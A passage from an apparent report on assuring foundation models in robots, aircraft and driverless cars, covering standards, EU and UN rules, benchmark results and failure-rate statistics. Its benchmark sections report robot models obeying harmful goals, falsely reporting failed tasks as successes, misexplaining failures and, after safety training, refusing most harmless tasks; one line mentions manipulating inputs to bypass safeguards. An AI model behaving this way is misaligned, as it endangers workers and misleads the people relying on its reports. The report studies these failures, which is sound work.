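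The class depends on the job as well as the technology. The braking-distance curve is plausibly Class I, and a small person detector with well-controlled data might reach Class II. A foundation model used to recognise people looks like Class III today. Engineers can name properties they want, such as robustness to odd postures, but they have no accepted methods for showing to SIL 2 that a model with billions of weights, trained by someone else, has those properties. The integrator's cheapest option is probably to keep the model at level C and leave the stopping function to the scanner.

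ISO/IEC also warn against models that keep learning in service. As such a model changes, its behaviour drifts from what engineers tested, so the earlier evidence becomes less and less relevant.

A planned successor to the report, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, can contain requirements because it is a set of technical specifications. BSI, the British standards body, reports in an undated entry that a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees was still writing it. The series applies to all types of AI and gives specific detail on machine learning. Large pre-trained models are therefore in scope, but that does not mean the series gives a workable method for assuring them.

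### Rules for AI in aviation

Aviation sets much tighter limits. ED-324, which SAE International publishes as ARP6983, will cover machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems. The August 2025 draft limits the first issue to models that are trained by supervised learning, on examples with known answers, and are "non-adaptive", meaning that they do not learn in service. Agogino and colleagues similarly limit their work to static models, whose weights and structure do not change after training, and to offline learning, in which the algorithm considers the whole training set at once.

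The draft also limits how much can depend on the model by excluding any aircraft component that the hazard assessment puts above level C. At level C, a failure might overload the crew or injure someone, but it should not cause a crash. SAE International and EUROCAE say this limit guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

A foundation model with frozen weights does not learn in service, so it meets the non-adaptive condition. The training condition is harder to meet. Developers usually first train the model to predict the next piece of unlabelled text, and many later add reinforcement learning. The first issue excludes reinforcement learning, so many current language models would fall outside it even with their weights frozen. A small "student" model, like those Waymo distils for its cars, might fit better because it learns offline from labelled examples. But the labels come from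 a large model that nobody has assured, and an assessor would be right to ask how anyone knows they are correct.

SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot, but they missed that date. As of late October, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

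The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules alongside the industry standard. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, a response to the EU's AI Act, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the proposal covers AI that helps people or shares tasks with them, and that its general standards address assurance, ethics and how people use the system. The comment period had ended in March, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

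In June 2026 EASA also released a new version of its concept paper, which extends its work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, which it calls "Level 3". EASA's programme now covers more of the methods behind modern foundation models, but the paper is not binding, and EASA still treated large language models as a research topic at its September conference. An aircraft maker that wants to use a foundation model for a critical function has no finished European rule under which to certify it.

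### Which approvals are binding

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract requires them. For the warehouse robot in the EU, the main law is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the machine's risks and show that it meets the essential health and safety requirements. The manufacturer can do this itself for most machines, but an independent body must take part if a safety component's behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer that sells a model with frozen weights may argue that the model stopped evolving before the sale, so the integrator would be wise to settle early with the assessor whether this rule applies.

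The AI Act was going to add a second set of duties for high-risk AI in machines. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, automatic logs and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the manufacturer should then need one conformity assessment where it might have needed two.

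Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves machinery without AI-specific duties for two years. It describes a forklift whose AI should detect people and apply the emergency brake. A worker steps out from behind boxes, the AI misses him, and the driver stops just in time. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the sensors, the training data or the model, because the forklift kept no record.

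The complaint about records is fair, since the duty to keep logs is among those delayed for machinery, but the gap is narrower than the article suggests. The forklift's maker must still assess the risk that the brake fails to react. Law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base that assessment on current technical standards, and to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability. Other regulated products also have until 2 August 2028, so machinery is not yet behind them. It will fall behind if the Commission is late, because machinery's duties, unlike those for the other products, are not yet in law. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) links the new dates to unfinished standards, and the wider simplification effort to demands from industry.

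Much will depend on whether a model counts as a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The planner meets the second condition if a bad plan can send the robot into someone, even if its purpose is only to deliver boxes. The European Union's explanatory text excludes AI that serves only efficiency or convenience, but to keep the planner out of the high-risk category, an integrator has to show that the scanner and brakes make its errors harmless.

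Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use. The Omnibus also sets up codes for the types of AI that an independent assessor is competent to judge. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and a surgical-robot maker that uses a foundation model would need an assessor with that code. The law thus provides for such products to be submitted for approval, but the codes do not specify what evidence is enough.

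On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, covers approval of vehicles from cars to buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of within about a month.

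Under these rules a manufacturer must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent human. It needs a safety case, a safety management system, and evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After approval it must monitor the vehicles and report what it finds. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the parallel global technical regulation sets no single pass mark for performance. Siddartha Khastgir, an automated-driving researcher, calls the regulation technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). A foundation model can therefore drive an approved car if the manufacturer can show that it is safe enough. Approval authorities will have to decide how much evidence is enough, and they have very little experience of this.

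In the United States, by contrast, a manufacturer certifies for itself that a new car meets the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the model before sale. The standards mostly cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, so a car with ordinary controls can meet them whatever software drives it. The regulator can investigate and order a recall after sale, and some states, including California, require permits for driverless operation. The US endorsed the UN's work, and the technical regulation described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes the same kind of safety case and three kinds of testing. The regulation would need federal rulemaking to become US law.

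Product liability law and official guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers that run industrial equipment) also influence what a careful integrator does, though neither offers a way to get a component approved.

Humanoid robots still lack a standard for falling, one of their most basic hazards. Unlike a wheeled warehouse robot, a humanoid falls over when it loses power, possibly onto a worker. ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial robots that need active balance, including those on four legs. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, told ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They began in May 2025 and aim to publish around May 2028, a schedule Franklin calls fast, and it probably is for standards work. Humanoids have already been used on Mercedes-Benz production lines, so their makers have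 to argue that the risk of falls is acceptable without an agreed standard.

### How to change a system after approval

Most of these rules treat a system as finished once it is approved. That worked well for relays and adequately for ordinary software, but AI developers expect to keep improving their models. The simplest solution is to freeze the model and treat each new version as a separate product. Agogino and colleagues describe this approach for aviation, with engineers collecting data in service, retraining offline, and replacing one static model with another. ISO/PAS 8800 has a similar sequence for cars, in which developers retrain the model, validate it and obtain approval again before releasing it.

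Someone then has to decide which changes are large enough to need a new approval. For products directly under the AI Act, the European Union's test is whether the design has changed "significantly". Systems already on the market before the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes that much. The exemption covers the whole type, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one surgical robot in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old model unchanged even when a newer one would be safer.

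The UN rules have not settled the matter either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for them still listed "system updates and thresholds" as further work in May 2026.

Medicine has the most developed alternative. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-enabled device submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain and test for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan may need a new review. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024.

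The FDA doesn't regulate warehouse robots, but the same method could apply to them. Suppose the customer replaces its workers' bright vests with dark green uniforms. A plan could allow the integrator to fine-tune the model on pictures of the new uniforms. The new version would have to detect people 3.15 m away, including kneeling people, at least as often as the old one did, and do no worse on any earlier test. The integrator would also keep the old version so that it could roll back all 100 robots.

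The AI Act has a comparable provision for systems that continue to learn. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and they were part of the first assessment. This provision is not one the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation, so the warehouse integrator cannot rely on it.

Such plans work best when the change is small and the maker knows what it is meant to do, as with adding pictures of a uniform. Moving the robot to the provider's next foundation model could replace every weight at once, perhaps after training on different data with different methods. The integrator could list the tests in its plan but could not describe the change, because the new model would not exist yet.

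## How do robots and vehicles run by foundation models fail in tests?

An integrator cannot describe in advance how the provider's next model will behave, so it has to test the model. Published tests show six main ways foundation models fail in machines. A model can misperceive the scene, describe it falsely, misjudge space or physics, carry out a dangerous instruction correctly, break down after a small change to a familiar scene, or lose track of a long task. The causes matter because the remedies differ. A better camera might help a robot that doesn't see a kneeling worker, but not one that sees him and drives on because someone told it to hurry.

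### Missing a danger or misreporting it

Many dangers, such as handing a cup of hot coffee to a child, depend on what things are and what people do with them. Researchers call the ability to avoid such dangers semantic safety, and Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure it. For the second version, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) started from US hospital reports of injuries. They used AI to turn these into 319 short text scenarios and 287 videos, and had five people label each one. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

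When scenarios were described in text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the right type of injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging how a proposed action would affect the danger, with a top score of 74%. They also recognised risks less well in video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and a smaller gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The videos showed different scenarios from the text, so some of the gap may come from harder cases. The gap still suggests that a model can identify a danger described in text but fail to recognise it in video.

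A robot can also fail by detecting a danger too late. Jindal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented each injury, and its answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average. The warehouse robot travels 1.1 m in that time, which is almost its whole stopping distance.

When a model misreads a scene, it may pass a false statement to the rest of the robot's software, commonly that a step has worked. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI-written programs for robots, cites a test called FailBench, in which thirteen detectors based on vision-language models judged whether a robot had completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Guessing scores 0.5. If the best detector were equally accurate on both, it would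 report nearly a quarter of failed attempts as successes. In the warehouse, a robot could then drive away from a box that is about to fall off its shelf.

A model can also notice a failure and explain it wrongly. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks with sequences of two to eight images. In each task, the model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask for missing information or proceed with precautions. In the sequences, it could also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. When Claude Opus 5.5 rightly chose to recover, it still misidentified what had gone wrong in 10.9% of cases. The figure was 17.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 47.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-source model. If a robot drops a box because it is wet and the model attributes the drop to poor aim, the robot will probably aim more carefully and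 drop the box again.

### Misjudging space, weight and grip

In another part of their test, Jindal and colleagues gave each model a picture and a rule about the robot's body, for example that it cannot lift more than 20 kg. The model had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. Across 164 pairs of pictures and rules, the models broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. They made the most errors about the gripper's shape and type. In one example, the robot had a simple clamp that would let an unbalanced object rotate out of its grip, and all three leading models chose an unsafe place to hold the object.

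The researchers designed these pictures to be difficult, so a robot on an ordinary shift should do better. Training also helped. A version of Google's embodied reasoning model that the researchers trained on only 200 more examples broke the rules less often than any other major model. Giving models more time to reason helped too, especially the small models that an integrator might run on the robot, but a moving robot may not have that time.

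*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a broader test of practical ability, measured how well language models plan a robot's actions, without a VLA to control its movements. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with multi-step spatial planning and social understanding, and extra training in embodied reasoning did not improve their scores. These results date from October 2025, before the current generation of models, so they may not reflect the current gap between models and people.

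### Obeying a dangerous instruction

A robot that sees and moves well can still cause harm by following a harmful instruction. Some tasks in Cui and colleagues' test have a harmful goal, and the model should refuse them. In the sequences, RoboBrain2.0-7B, a model built for robots, agreed to proceed with 83.5% of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra with 1.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with none. The best models almost never make this mistake, but an integrator who needs a small onboard model may not be able to use them.

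Most dangerous instructions do not sound harmful. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) contrasts two tests on this point. SafeAgentBench, an early test, mainly checks whether a robot abandons a task when the instruction is hazardous. IS-Bench gives neutral instructions for household tasks, and the danger appears as the surroundings change. The robot should then remove the danger and finish the task rather than refuse it.

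When a task needed precautions, leading models sometimes chose the right type of response and identified the right risk but failed to propose an adequate way to handle it. Among the sequences where a model got the first two parts right, this happened in 27.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. For example, if the warehouse robot has to carry a drum of solvent past someone who is welding, the model might correctly identify that sparks could ignite the solvent but still send the robot along that route.

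Kim and colleagues add that people can deliberately manipulate what such a model reads or sees in order to get past its safeguards.

### Failing after a small change

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, completed 97.8% of them. But the tasks look much like the demonstrations that developers use for training, so a high score may only show that the model can repeat a familiar movement in a familiar scene.

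*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests robot models by changing the LIBERO tasks in seven ways: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. There are 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and the official rules allow developers to train a model only on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to 69.6% overall, and to 31.9% when the arm started in a different pose. The original OpenVLA had a success rate of 15.6% overall and almost never succeeded after a camera change.

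*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) builds 66 simulated scenarios with hazards. In these, changes to the scene or the image made behaviour far less safe than ordinary rewording of orders did. Such changes are common in real use. For example, if a forklift knocks a robot's camera out of line, the robot may go back to work with a view its model was never trained on. An integrator who tests only reworded orders would miss this.

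Another approach is to have a model write a program for the robot and correct it when it fails. Li and colleagues tested one such system, ASPIRE, on LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered tasks. Recording and rerunning each step, together with a library of earlier solutions, raised its success rate from 14% to 62%. A search over many candidate programs added another 10 percentage points, but the system still failed more than a quarter of the time.

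ASPIRE's developers ran these tests themselves, and Li and colleagues report the figures in their survey.

### Losing track of a long task

In a long task, a model must remember what has already happened. Some of the robot models in Cui and colleagues' test did much worse on sequences than on single images. On the strictest score, which requires a model to identify the right risk, give the right response and propose a workable next step, MiMo-Embodied-7B got 35.8% on single images and 7.8% on sequences.

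The researchers then shuffled the earlier images in each sequence for five models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 57.4% to 44.4%, so it had been using the order of events. The scores of the other four models, all weaker, changed by about one point or less. A robot that ignores the order of events can't reliably tell whether it is about to pick up a box or has just put it down.

Stronger models also misjudge how a task is going. GPT-6 Astra judged a task's progress correctly 63.9% of the time, and whether the robot could recover from its current state 54.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 called a human in 22.2% of the cases that the robot could have handled alone, which wastes time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made the more dangerous error of trying to recover by itself in 84.9% of the cases that needed a human. The test sequences average fewer than five images, so these results are a poor guide to performance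 on a task that lasts several minutes.

### How a robot can succeed and still be unsafe

The LIBERO benchmark counts a task as a success if the objects end up in the right place, regardless of how the robot moved them. Fan and colleagues kept its tasks and success criterion but added a safety score based on the whole movement. They recorded forces and positions in the simulator and checked them against eight types of limit. For example, contact force must stay below 200 newtons, the arm must not move a nearby object more than 5 mm, and a carried object must not tilt more than 15°. A limit applies only where it makes sense for the task, so the arm may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack. An attempt counts as unsafe if it breaks any applicable limit, even briefly.

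The researchers ran eighteen models 800 times each. VLA-Adapter had the best safety score, and its published percentages imply these counts:

| | Stayed within limits | Broke a limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 645 | 136 | 781 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Total | 656 | 144 | 800 |

The model succeeded in 97.6% of attempts and was unsafe in 18%. Most of the unsafe attempts still put the object in the right place, so they counted as successes. By the same measure, the warehouse robot would succeed if it delivered a box to packing station 3 after pushing a stack of pallets into the aisle. The fifteen models with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18–28% of attempts.

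More capable models were not necessarily safer. In a simulated kitchen, Fan and colleagues compared five models over 900 attempts each. The weakest succeeded about 388 times and the strongest about 737 times, but each was unsafe in roughly half of its attempts. About 159 of the strongest model's 349 extra successes broke a safety limit.

Fan and colleagues suggest that these models are trained to copy actions or reach a goal, without being penalised for force or disturbance along the way. To test a remedy, they collected 607 pairs of successful attempts, with one safe and one unsafe attempt from the same starting state in each pair, and trained one model, π0.5, to prefer the safe ones. Its unsafe attempts fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, averaged over three training runs, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The training therefore made the model considerably safer without making it better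 at the task, though 9.2% is still high.

The rates depend heavily on the limits. Moving a salt shaker 6 mm counts as unsafe, though few people would call that dangerous. With much looser limits, including 500 newtons and 50 mm, the average unsafe share falls from 22% to 5% on the table and from 51% to 18% in the kitchen. In one kitchen task, every success by every model broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. The gap also appeared outside simulation, in a small trial with a real robot arm where 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe.

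### Do stronger models remove these failures?

Even in early 2025, models had little room left to improve on written questions, though the usual reply to such results is that the next model will do better. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the desired answers about 90% of the time on questions based on hospital injuries.

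Altered scenes are a better test of progress. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports LIBERO-Plus results for a model that also learns to predict how a scene will change. The table compares its success rates with those of the two older models.

| Model | All changes | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 28.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% |
| ΔWAM | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |

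Changes to the starting pose are barely a problem any more for the newest model, but it performs only slightly better than OpenVLA-OFT with a moved camera, and worse with a new layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that another 2026 model, w²VLA, succeeded 88.1% of the time with noisy images but only 9.8% with a moved camera. A better average can hide a new weakness, so an integrator who replaces a model would have to repeat the tests for each type of change.

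Cui and colleagues' results for three successive OpenAI models are also mixed. On single images, the strictest score rose from 48.5% for GPT-5.5 to 50.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra. On sequences, it fell from 60.9% to 57.4% and then 57.2%, a drop small enough to be chance. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.5 at recognising when to call a human, but it was more likely to proceed when it should have refused, asked, taken precautions or called someone. It made that error in 7.0% of the relevant sequences, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5.5 (about 27 and 7 cases out of 384, inferred from the published percentages). Google's models improved more clearly on sequences, from 37.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 52.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

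A model can also make fewer dangerous errors simply by being more cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 safety examples, it no longer accepted any harmful goal in their test, but it also held back on 71.9% of the harmless sequences. A warehouse robot that behaved like this would often stop when there was no danger, and its supervisor would soon be tempted to override it.

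Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor, but these are the developer's own results. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work.

Stronger models avoid some failures, especially plain obedience to harmful requests, but other failures are still far too common for a model to be the only protection. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the sixteen models on Cui and colleagues' strictest score, got some part of the decision wrong in 38.5% of sequences.

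### What the tests leave out

In a question-and-answer test, the model only describes what it would do, so the test can't show whether the robot could do it in time. Some of the score may not depend on seeing the danger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% on Cui and colleagues' single-image tasks, and 32.3% when it received only the written instruction. The scoring is also lenient in one respect, because a response can pass with only half of the precautions in the reference answer.

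Cui and colleagues used AI-generated images because staging many of the hazards would be unsafe. GPT-5 marked the answers and passed about 5% of those that human experts had failed. OpenAI's models also helped to create and check the tasks, which could have favoured other OpenAI models. But Claude Opus 5.5, which was not used in that work, came first, and it stayed first when the researchers tried two other models as markers.

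In a "closed-loop" test, the model's actions change what it sees next, so small errors can add up. Suppose a VLA steers a car 0.1 m too far to the left each second. If engineers test it on recorded video, each new frame shows the road from the position of the original, well-driven car, so each error looks tiny. In a closed-loop test, the car would be 1 m off course after ten seconds unless the model corrected itself, and its cameras might show a view that no human driver in its training data had. Errors can also add up this way in Waymo's cars on public roads, but a carmaker needs to find them before anyone rides in the car.

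LIBERO and the simulated kitchen are closed-loop but contain no people, so Fan and colleagues could measure a blow to a cupboard but not how close the arm came to a person's face. Their simulator also smooths out brief, hard impacts, which matter most for injuries. A test's definition of success can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed attempts involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or contradicted.

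People also change their behaviour around robots. If the warehouse robot always stops, workers may start stepping in front of it without looking, and a failure to stop would then be more dangerous than tests with cautious volunteers suggest. Kim and colleagues list such mutual adaptation among the reasons fixed safety limits are not enough.

Rare failures are even harder to find. DIVA's evaluation runs each LIBERO-Plus variant once, so a model that fails one attempt in a hundred on a variant will usually pass it. These benchmarks do not measure failures per hour, so nobody can compare their results with the SIL 2 limit for the robot's stopping function.

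## How much testing would show that such a system is safe enough?

An integrator can measure how often the robots fail per hour by running them and counting the failures. This test quickly exposes a bad robot. A day of testing would be enough to reject Fan and colleagues' retrained robot arm model, which still broke a safety limit in 9.2% of attempts. Testing is harder when the robot works well, because the integrator then has to show that a failure nobody has seen is very rare.

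### What a clean record proves

Suppose the robots run for n hours without a dangerous failure. If failures strike independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The integrator wants the highest rate that could still plausibly have produced this clean record. The usual cut-off for "plausibly" is 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were above 3/n, the robots would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

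To show that the stopping function meets the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the integrator needs 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. The customer's 100 robots run a combined 500,000 hours a year, so this would take them six years. The SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ requires 30 million hours, which would take this fleet 60 years, or 1,000 robots running day and night 3.4 years.

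A good robot can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, ten times better than SIL 2 requires, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million hours. One failure raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n, so the integrator would need 4.7 million hours in total. If the integrator fixes the fault, the software has changed and, strictly speaking, the count of hours restarts from zero.

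The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, so nobody may update the model for six years. It also assumes that the test conditions match those of later use. All 100 robots work in one building, with the same lighting and mostly the same people, so their operating hours are weaker evidence of safety in a second warehouse where workers wear heavy coats.

The upper limit of 3/n also holds only if someone notices every failure. A robot may fail to recognise a kneeling man but happen to pass him with 10 cm to spare, and nobody records the failure. If staff and logs record only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

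Engineers did these calculations for aircraft software long before foundation models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems that may fail only about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this on a single machine would take some 340,000 years of running without failure. The paper also examines having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, they would very rarely all fail together. But programmers tend to make related mistakes, and measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as the test that the voting was meant to avoid.

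Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer with no prior opinion about a system's failure rate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. After seeing the system run for n hours without failure, she should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failure. For example, six years without failure would give about even odds of six more. Good development practice adds some confidence, but nobody could quantify how much.

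### Adding what engineers knew before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to quantify earlier evidence without overstating it. Suppose that, after code reviews and component tests, the engineers are 90% confident that the stopping function's failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷ per hour. They make no claim about how the remaining 10% of probability is distributed over higher failure rates.

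The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. It places the whole 90% at exactly 10⁻⁷, and the other 10% just above the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. A rate barely over the limit is the worst case because it is the unacceptable rate most likely to survive the test. After n clean hours, the confidence that the function meets SIL 2 is at least

θe^(−an) / (θe^(−an) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn))

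where θ is the prior confidence (0.9), a is 10⁻⁷ and b is 10⁻⁶. The table gives the clean hours needed to reach 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁷ or better | Clean hours needed | Years for the fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830,000 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 6.5 |

Strong prior evidence therefore saves years of testing, and a prior confidence of 50% saves nothing compared with the 3/n rule.

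The prior confidence has to come from outside the method. For a laser scanner and a small controller, the integrator can argue for 90% from component failure data and from code that reviewers have read. For a foundation model trained by someone else on data the integrator has never seen, 90% would be a guess, and the result would depend heavily on it. An engineer who guessed 95%, for example, would need no test. The method also still assumes that the software doesn't change, that the test conditions are representative and that failures are detected.

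### Waymo's crash record

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the 3/n rule to cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American traffic kills 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. They estimated that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

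Waymo has almost reached the first of these distances, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That doesn't pass Kalra and Paddock's test, because Waymo changed its software along the way and its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports a death in August, and the test counts deaths regardless of fault.

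Waymo instead compares its rates of more common crashes with those of human drivers. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding motorways, and Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most. The intervals in the table are calculated from the approximate crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crashes, Waymo against expected | Reduction (95% interval) |
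|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 against 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 against 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 against 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the first of these covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. The newer totals are Waymo's own updates.

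Only some of the choices behind the table favour Waymo. Waymo adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, where it would probably make Waymo look better. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only if it can get the police report, so the count of three may be too low.

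The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, checked the record independently, although it still had to use Waymo's own mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which has not yet been peer-reviewed, covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They concluded that such a person would not have called in 78% of the incidents across all companies.

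Sixty-four driverless Waymo crashes remained, and Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25–0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11–0.32). Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles much less often than human drivers did.

The same data include too few crashes with cyclists to show whether Waymo's cars were safer for them than human drivers. Waymo had three such crashes, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous. Waymo's longer record is more informative, with nine cyclist injury crashes when human drivers would have had about 65.

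*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), an early paper on the company's test drives, points out that rarer events take more miles to measure, and so do smaller differences between the rates being compared. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but its cars have driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes on average over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

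Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's death rate differs from human drivers', and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to test this. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about one on average, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

The comparison has other limits. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a rate below it does not make a fleet "safe". Older cars may also raise the human rate, though apparently only slightly. In an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for human drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing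 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

Analysts also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The results may not hold in new places or for other companies. Most competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can compare the kinds of crash those companies' cars have but can't calculate a crash rate.

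Waymo's record is the best any foundation model has in a dangerous machine, but it still falls short of what a standard like IEC 61508 can require. At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's mileage comes to about 11 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time give a rate of roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with an upper limit near 7 × 10⁻⁷. This is only a rough comparison, because a crash isn't the same as a failed safety function and someone else may have caused it. But even with no serious crashes, 11 million hours would be too few to support a claim of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

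### The school buses

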